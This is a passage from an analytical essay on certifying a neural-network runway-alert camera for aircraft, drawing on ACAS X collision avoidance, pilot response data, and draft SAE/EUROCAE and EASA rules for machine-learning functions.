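The alert rate has no such baseline. The airlines' rejection of the first collision avoidance prototypes shows that a limit exists, but a limit for traffic alerts can't be used to predict how many needless go-arounds a crew will tolerate.

### Crews respond predictably

For ACAS X this premise held in part. Most simulations assume that pilots take five seconds to respond, which is about right. Stroeve cites on-board recordings of 79 RAs at four European airlines between 2002 and 2004, in which the average delay was close to five seconds, with a typical variation of 1.5 seconds. Most of these pilots accelerated more gently than the simulated ones, though. Simulated pilots also follow RAs much more reliably than real crews do.

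Validation studies allow for disobedience by mixing two sets of simulations:

P = R · P₁₀₀ + (1 − R) · P₀

P₁₀₀ is the probability of an NMAC when both crews always respond, P₀ is the probability when one of them never does, and R is the probability of a response. According to Stroeve, this calculation assumes that a crew that ignores the first RA also ignores all later ones, and it leaves out encounters in which neither crew responds.

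For the camera, the same formula shows which improvements would prevent the most collisions. Suppose 10% of the dangerous approaches end in a collision when crews obey the alert, all of them do when crews don't, and 80% of crews obey. Then 28% end in a collision. A better network that halves the 10% lowers this to 24%, while raising obedience to 90% lowers it to 19%.

A go-around is a single, practised manoeuvre with no choice of direction, so its timing should be easier to predict than the response to an RA. The harder problem is that obedience may depend on the alerts themselves. Let r be the share of crews who obey multiplied by the share of harm that an obeyed alert averts, for example 0.89 × 0.9 = 0.8. If crews lose confidence and only 60% obey, r falls to 0.54 and the threshold rises from 0.0125 to 0.0185, so the rule gives fewer alerts. That is correct if the loss of confidence is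 permanent, but if needless alerts caused it, the threshold should probably have been higher from the start. A cost function with a fixed r can't represent the effect of alerts on obedience.

The pilot survey is somewhat reassuring, since the most common reason for not following an RA was that the crew were already watching or avoiding the other aircraft. Crews who can see an empty runway have an equally good reason to ignore an alert from the camera. Ignoring these alerts mainly in good weather would reduce safety only slightly, provided that crews still follow them in fog.

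### The logic is fixed and readable

The runway network could stay fixed in service, as the ACAS X table does, because a network does not have to keep learning after its designers install it.

A network is harder to read than the ACAS X table. In principle, anyone can look up an entry in the table and see the expected cost of a climb in that state. A network's parameters are just as open to inspection, but no single parameter means anything by itself. Nobody reads all of the table's millions of entries either, and the notch in the policy plots came as a surprise. But people did see the notch, because a table with five variables can be plotted in slices that fit on a page. An image has too many variables for that. For the camera, engineers could plot the decision half, with the reported probability on one axis and the time to touchdown on the other. They would still have to rely on statistics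 and examples to understand the perception half.

Retraining a network to fix its errors at dusk may change its answers at noon, and Cone and colleagues found that even networks trained with identical costs can behave very differently. Engineers who retrain the camera's network therefore have to repeat the whole set of tests. The ACAS X team also repeated its tests after every round of tuning, but could usually tell which cost had caused a change.

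### What regulators ask of learned functions

The main industry standard and the main European rules for learned functions are still drafts. SAE International, an engineering standards body, has worked with EUROCAE on the industry standard since 2019. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation for an FAA meeting, the first issue covers only models that engineers train on labelled examples before installation and that do not learn afterwards. The runway network and the networks that copy the ACAS Xu table would qualify. The policy that Cone and colleagues trained by trial and error would not be covered until a second issue, which is to include reinforcement learning.

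The draft first issue also applies only to functions up to assurance level C. Aviation assigns each function a level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to E, where it would have no effect on safety. A company must therefore first assess how bad a failure would be, and it cannot use the standard if the function is level A or B. A runway camera that only supports the crew and the controller might stay within the limit, but one that allowed airlines to land in worse weather probably would not.

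The first ballot on the standard, in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. According to EUROCAE's *WG-114* page, the target is now 31 December 2026, and a report on reinforcement learning is planned for mid-2027.

In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's AI Act. Comments closed in March, and EASA had not answered them as of September 2026, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) also released for comment a third issue of its concept paper, which adds coverage of reinforcement learning and systems that operate with no human present.

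In a summary of its approach for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) sorts applications by how much they leave to people. The runway camera would be Level 1, since it helps the crew decide, and a version that flew the go-around itself under the crew's supervision would be Level 2. EASA suggests that authorities ask an applicant how it selected its data, whether the data are representative, whether the tests cover normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how it will detect worsening performance after installation. The applicant also has to state the conditions in which the model is meant to work, which for the camera would include the light and weather. The camera's probabilities have to be calibrated in those same conditions.

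Neither the presentation nor EASA's summary contains an alert rate. The first issue of the industry standard omits human factors, and a subgroup is preparing a separate report on them. EASA does mention alerts as part of the human role, where authorities should ask how the applicant has addressed "alerts, explanations, override and training". It also warns that people may trust a system too much or too little.

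There is still room for an alert rate. SAE International and EUROCAE treat safety in machine learning as performance at set thresholds with an accepted level of error, and an applicant could make one of those thresholds a number of alerts per 1,000 landings. So far, nothing in these documents requires that. This may not be an oversight, since the measures for ACAS X also came from outside the general software standards. They came from the FAA's programme, SESAR and the committees that wrote the collision avoidance standard. An alert rate for runway cameras would most naturally belong in a standard for runway alerts. If nobody writes that standard, a network could meet every general requirement and still alert so often that crews switch it off.

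### ACAS X as a certification precedent

Katz and colleagues call the move from written rules to a table of costs a significant step towards regulators accepting more complex decision systems, but they draw modest conclusions from it. They expect systems with neural networks to need new regulatory processes that consider the broader system around the network, and they think experience with collision avoidance can inspire these processes. Their caution deserves some weight because several of them worked on ACAS X and the FAA supported the review.

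Stroeve writes that dynamic programming can be seen as reinforcement learning done offline for a completely known system, but the ACAS Xa developers did not know their system completely. They had to guess how pilots and aircraft would behave and revise the reward function until the results looked right. This would support the stronger claim that regulators have already accepted a close relative of a learned policy.

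By contrast, *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025), a paper from the German aerospace centre DLR, argues that the existing certification framework is unsuitable for systems developed from data because it depends on development from requirements. According to SAE International and EUROCAE, the existing standards have people write software that others can understand, with source code they can trace back to its intended function, which they can't do with a trained model.

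The ACAS X table is part of the published standard, so for a manufacturer it is itself the requirement. ACAS X is therefore not the counterexample it seems to be, though nobody can trace a single entry in the table to a requirement behind it. The unit must return the costs in the table and choose the lowest-cost action, and an inspector can check that it does. The RTCA and EUROCAE committees were responsible for judging whether the table was any good. ACAS X is a precedent for accepting logic that nobody wrote by hand, on statistical evidence of how it behaves, but not for approving the way a company collects data and trains a model, which is the main subject of the new rules.

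A committee could try to standardise the runway network too, but it would also have to fix the camera, lens and mounting, because the camera sits at a different height on each type of aircraft. The collision avoidance standards instead limit a sensor's errors and leave its design to the manufacturer. For example, an altimeter must be within 135 ft of the true altitude at sea level with a probability of 99.7%. The equivalent for the network would be limits on how far its reported probability may differ from the true one, in stated conditions and near the alert threshold, and on how long a mistake may last. The decision table could then go into a standard much as the ACAS X table did. An engineer can check an altimeter in an afternoon with a pressure chamber, but checking the network against its limits would take thousands of filmed approaches, and new tests after every retraining.
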